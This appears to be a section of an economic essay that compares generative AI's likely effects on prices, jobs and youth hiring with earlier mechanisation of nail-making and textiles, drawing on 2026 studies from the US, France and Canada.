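If a task takes a worker an hour at a wage of $40, and checking AI's work takes 15 minutes, AI is worth using as long as the computing costs less than $30. But even if computing were free, the checking would cost $10, so the cost of the task can't fall by more than three-quarters. The real price of nails fell by nine-tenths. To match that, checking could take no more than six minutes, unless software did some of it.

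The formula assumes that AI's work, once checked, is as good as a person's. If buyers can't judge quality, sellers may skip the checking, and a lower price no longer shows that buyers are better off. The gain also becomes harder to measure. Sichel could treat the price gap between cut and wire nails as a sign of the difference in their quality because builders knew both kinds well. The same method would fail for two pieces of legal advice if clients couldn't tell which was better.

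Nails and cloth benefited most people by getting cheaper, but French firms don't expect AI to make their own products much cheaper. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, and 31 per cent of those using it said it had already raised their productivity. Firms expect larger productivity gains and somewhat fewer jobs over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices.

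If the firms are right about prices, buyers will gain little, and sales won't grow enough to replace the lost jobs, whereas sales of cotton cloth did for a time. But the firms may be wrong. The manufacturer in Babbage's example also kept the old price at first, then lowered it to sell more.

### One task or many

Each craft machine did one kind of work. For decades, nail-cutting machines could not put heads on the nails. People who lost one job could look for another that machines did not yet do, and sometimes a machine increased the demand for such work, as spinning machines did for handloom weaving.

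An AI system can write, translate, program and answer customers' questions. Esposito and Zhang cite a 2024 estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers, and at least half the tasks of 19 per cent. The systems have improved since. A Stourbridge nailer could find work in a coal mine because nail machines did not dig coal, but a translator who retrains as a bookkeeper may find that AI already does much of that work too.

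On the other hand, a technology that takes over part of many jobs may leave most people employed. Losing a third of one's tasks is easier to live with than losing a trade, provided the employer still needs as many people to do the rest.

### Decades or years

Cartwright patented his first power loom in 1785, and Britain took nearly thirty years to reach 2,400 power looms. Generative AI has spread much faster. Esposito and Zhang compare the share of working Americans who used three technologies in their jobs.

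| Technology | Counted from | Share using it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | First mass-market models, 1977 | 25 per cent after 7 years, 46 per cent after 16 |
| Internet | Commercial opening, 1995 | 42 per cent after 6 years |
| Generative AI | OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | 45 per cent after 7 years |

The table probably understates how fast AI spread, because hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work. If we count from the product that made each technology common, computers took 12 years from the IBM PC of 1981 to reach 46 per cent, and AI took about three and a half years from ChatGPT to reach 45 per cent. Firms have been slower than workers to adopt AI. In October 2026, 24 per cent of American businesses with employees used it. Many people who use AI at work use it only a little, so these figures are better evidence of how fast AI can reach workers than of how many jobs it has changed.

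The speed of the change matters partly because retirement can absorb a slow decline. Suppose people work for forty years and their ages are evenly spread. If employers stop hiring, the occupation shrinks by a fortieth of its original size each year, and halves in twenty years without anyone losing a job. If the need for workers halves in five years instead, only an eighth of them retire in that time, and another three-eighths have to leave. Black Country nailing shrank slowly towards the end, as young people stopped entering it. A fast change would push out many more people mid-career, though it might spare them decades of competing with machines by accepting lower pay.

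### Whether new work will follow

Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang (2026) argue that a new technology destroys jobs before it creates them. Yilei Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, argues that AI is taking over the kind of work people moved into when earlier technologies displaced them.

Esposito and Zhang compare two uses of the same AI system. An established software firm that uses it to answer customers' questions soon needs fewer hours of work, because it already has customers and a queue of questions. For an entrepreneur who uses it to build a new product, programming gets cheaper immediately, but the product still needs testing, approval and customers before the business hires many people.

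Their historical evidence comes from the spread of computers. Between 1978 and 1998, American firms founded before 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs overall, while newer firms added 43 million and came to employ 42 per cent of workers. These figures alone are weak evidence about the effect of computers, because every firm founded since 1978 counts as newer, so we would expect newer firms to provide most of the growth anyway.

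A comparison between industries is more useful. By 1982 older firms had lost more jobs in the industries most exposed to automation, a statistically clear result. By 1998 newer firms seem to have added more jobs in those industries, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

Esposito and Zhang also simulate an economy in which AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient and new projects become easier to start. If the improvement comes all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6 per cent and real wages by 9 per cent, and hours recover after about three years. If it comes gradually over seven years, hours fall by only 0.23 per cent and recover after about seven years.

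The simulation can't show who gets the new work. It treats the country as one household that earns the wages and owns all the firms, so the household that loses hours also receives the profits. Ricardo and Knight similarly treated the labouring class as one person.

Up to early 2026, industries more exposed to language models had neither lost nor gained significantly more jobs than others. Esposito and Zhang say their model predicts this, but acknowledge that we would see the same result if AI had no effect. They find more support in two studies of start-ups, which report that 10 to 20 per cent more firms formed in the industries where AI could help most.

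Yilei Zhang, an engineer, writes about what he calls coordinative work, which in a factory means deciding what to make, scheduling it, finding the causes of faults and settling conflicts between cost and quality. In his account, mechanisation displaced craft workers but created jobs for machine operators and supervisors. Later automation displaced operators but created jobs for planners and engineers. AI can now do some of the planners' work, and he sees no obvious higher level for people to move to, except a smaller number of jobs overseeing the AI.

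This argument is mainly conceptual. Zhang cites a survey of industrial AI agents in which only 9.1 per cent had evidence related to deployment, and he says that AI has not yet displaced this layer of work. The absence of an obvious next level is also weak evidence, since few people in 1800 could have described the jobs that railways would create.

His account of the past fits whole industries better than it fits the people who lost their work. Nailers mostly moved to jobs at a similar level, in mines and workshops, and many hand spinners found no other work. Few of either became planners or overseers. If displaced workers seldom moved up, losing higher-level jobs to AI may matter less to them than to their children, who might have reached those jobs. Whether AI also takes the jobs at their own level matters more to them. Much physical work still seems safer. Zhang cites a 2025 test in which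 a robot system succeeded in about 60 per cent of simple grasping tasks, though robots may have improved since.

The two papers conflict over how much paid work new products will need. In Esposito and Zhang's model, every new product needs a fixed amount of human work to keep running. If AI does that work too, as Yilei Zhang's argument suggests, new firms could multiply without hiring many people.

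Early evidence on this is mixed. One of the start-up studies, by Bena, Bian and Giannetti, found that new firms were smaller but employment and wages grew in the more exposed industries. In 2024 the number of American businesses with no employees rose by 1.56 million, while private employers added 0.89 million jobs. Most businesses without employees are part-time, and nobody knows how many of the new ones exist because of AI.

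### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. The researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect, and found no sign of mass job losses. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

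Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore have 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others, compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than losing more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

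Critics doubted from the start that AI was the cause. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms.

The difference between age groups is weaker evidence than it may seem, because an employer who wants to cut costs for any reason can stop hiring before dismissing anyone. The way people use AI is better evidence, because young workers fared worse mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and not in those where people use it to help with their own work.

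The evidence has other weaknesses, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, adds that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the details of the calculation. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

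France has a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist the work. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hires in office jobs at 28 per cent. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

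These figures measure hiring, so they do not mean that 28 per cent fewer young people have office jobs. Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts were also ending, and that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Part of the fall in hiring may have come from firms needing fewer replacements because fewer people left.

A Statistics Canada study of November 2026, by contrast, found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

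Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found in an earlier study for the same agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, that employment had generally grown whether or not occupations were exposed to AI. They could not separate the effects of AI from the after-effects of the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States.

Even in Canada, people in exposed occupations have faced a rising risk of unemployment since 2019, according to the Bank of Canada, mainly because unemployed people find jobs less easily rather than because more people lose or leave jobs. All three countries therefore have evidence of weaker hiring in exposed work, and the dispute is over how much of it AI explains. AI probably explains some of the American gap, since the losses are concentrated where it replaces tasks, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how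 much.

### What these data would have missed

ADP's records would not have included hand spinners, because the sample consists of full-time employees and spinners worked at home for merchants who paid them by the piece. For the sailcloth maker John Hart, the records might have included the 30 people who carried flax to his 8,000 spinners, but not the spinners themselves.

A merchant could cut a weaver's piece rate from one week to the next. Freelancers and contractors are in a similar position today, whereas employers rarely cut salaries and tend to hire fewer people instead. If AI is pushing down anyone's pay as quickly as weavers' pay fell, it is probably the pay of people who sell their work by the piece, most of whom do not appear in payroll records.

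The main ADP sample also leaves out firms founded after January 2021, where Esposito and Zhang expect many of the new jobs to be. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same pattern when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but warn that ADP's customers may not represent new businesses well.

Household surveys would have done better, because they cover people wherever they work. But they would have counted a spinner who had stopped looking for work as outside the labour force, much as later historians did.

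A graduate whom no firm hires never appears in payroll records. The 19 per cent is a shortfall in jobs, and it doesn't show whether the missing young people found other work, stayed in education or had no job. Schneider has the same difficulty when he compares women's work around 1770 with that in 1834. A fall in the number of young workers need not mean that young people are worse off. By 1911 hardly any young men in the Black Country became nailers, because they could get better jobs. The Bank of Canada's evidence helps to rule out such a harmless explanation for Canada, because it concerns unemployed people who are having more trouble finding work.
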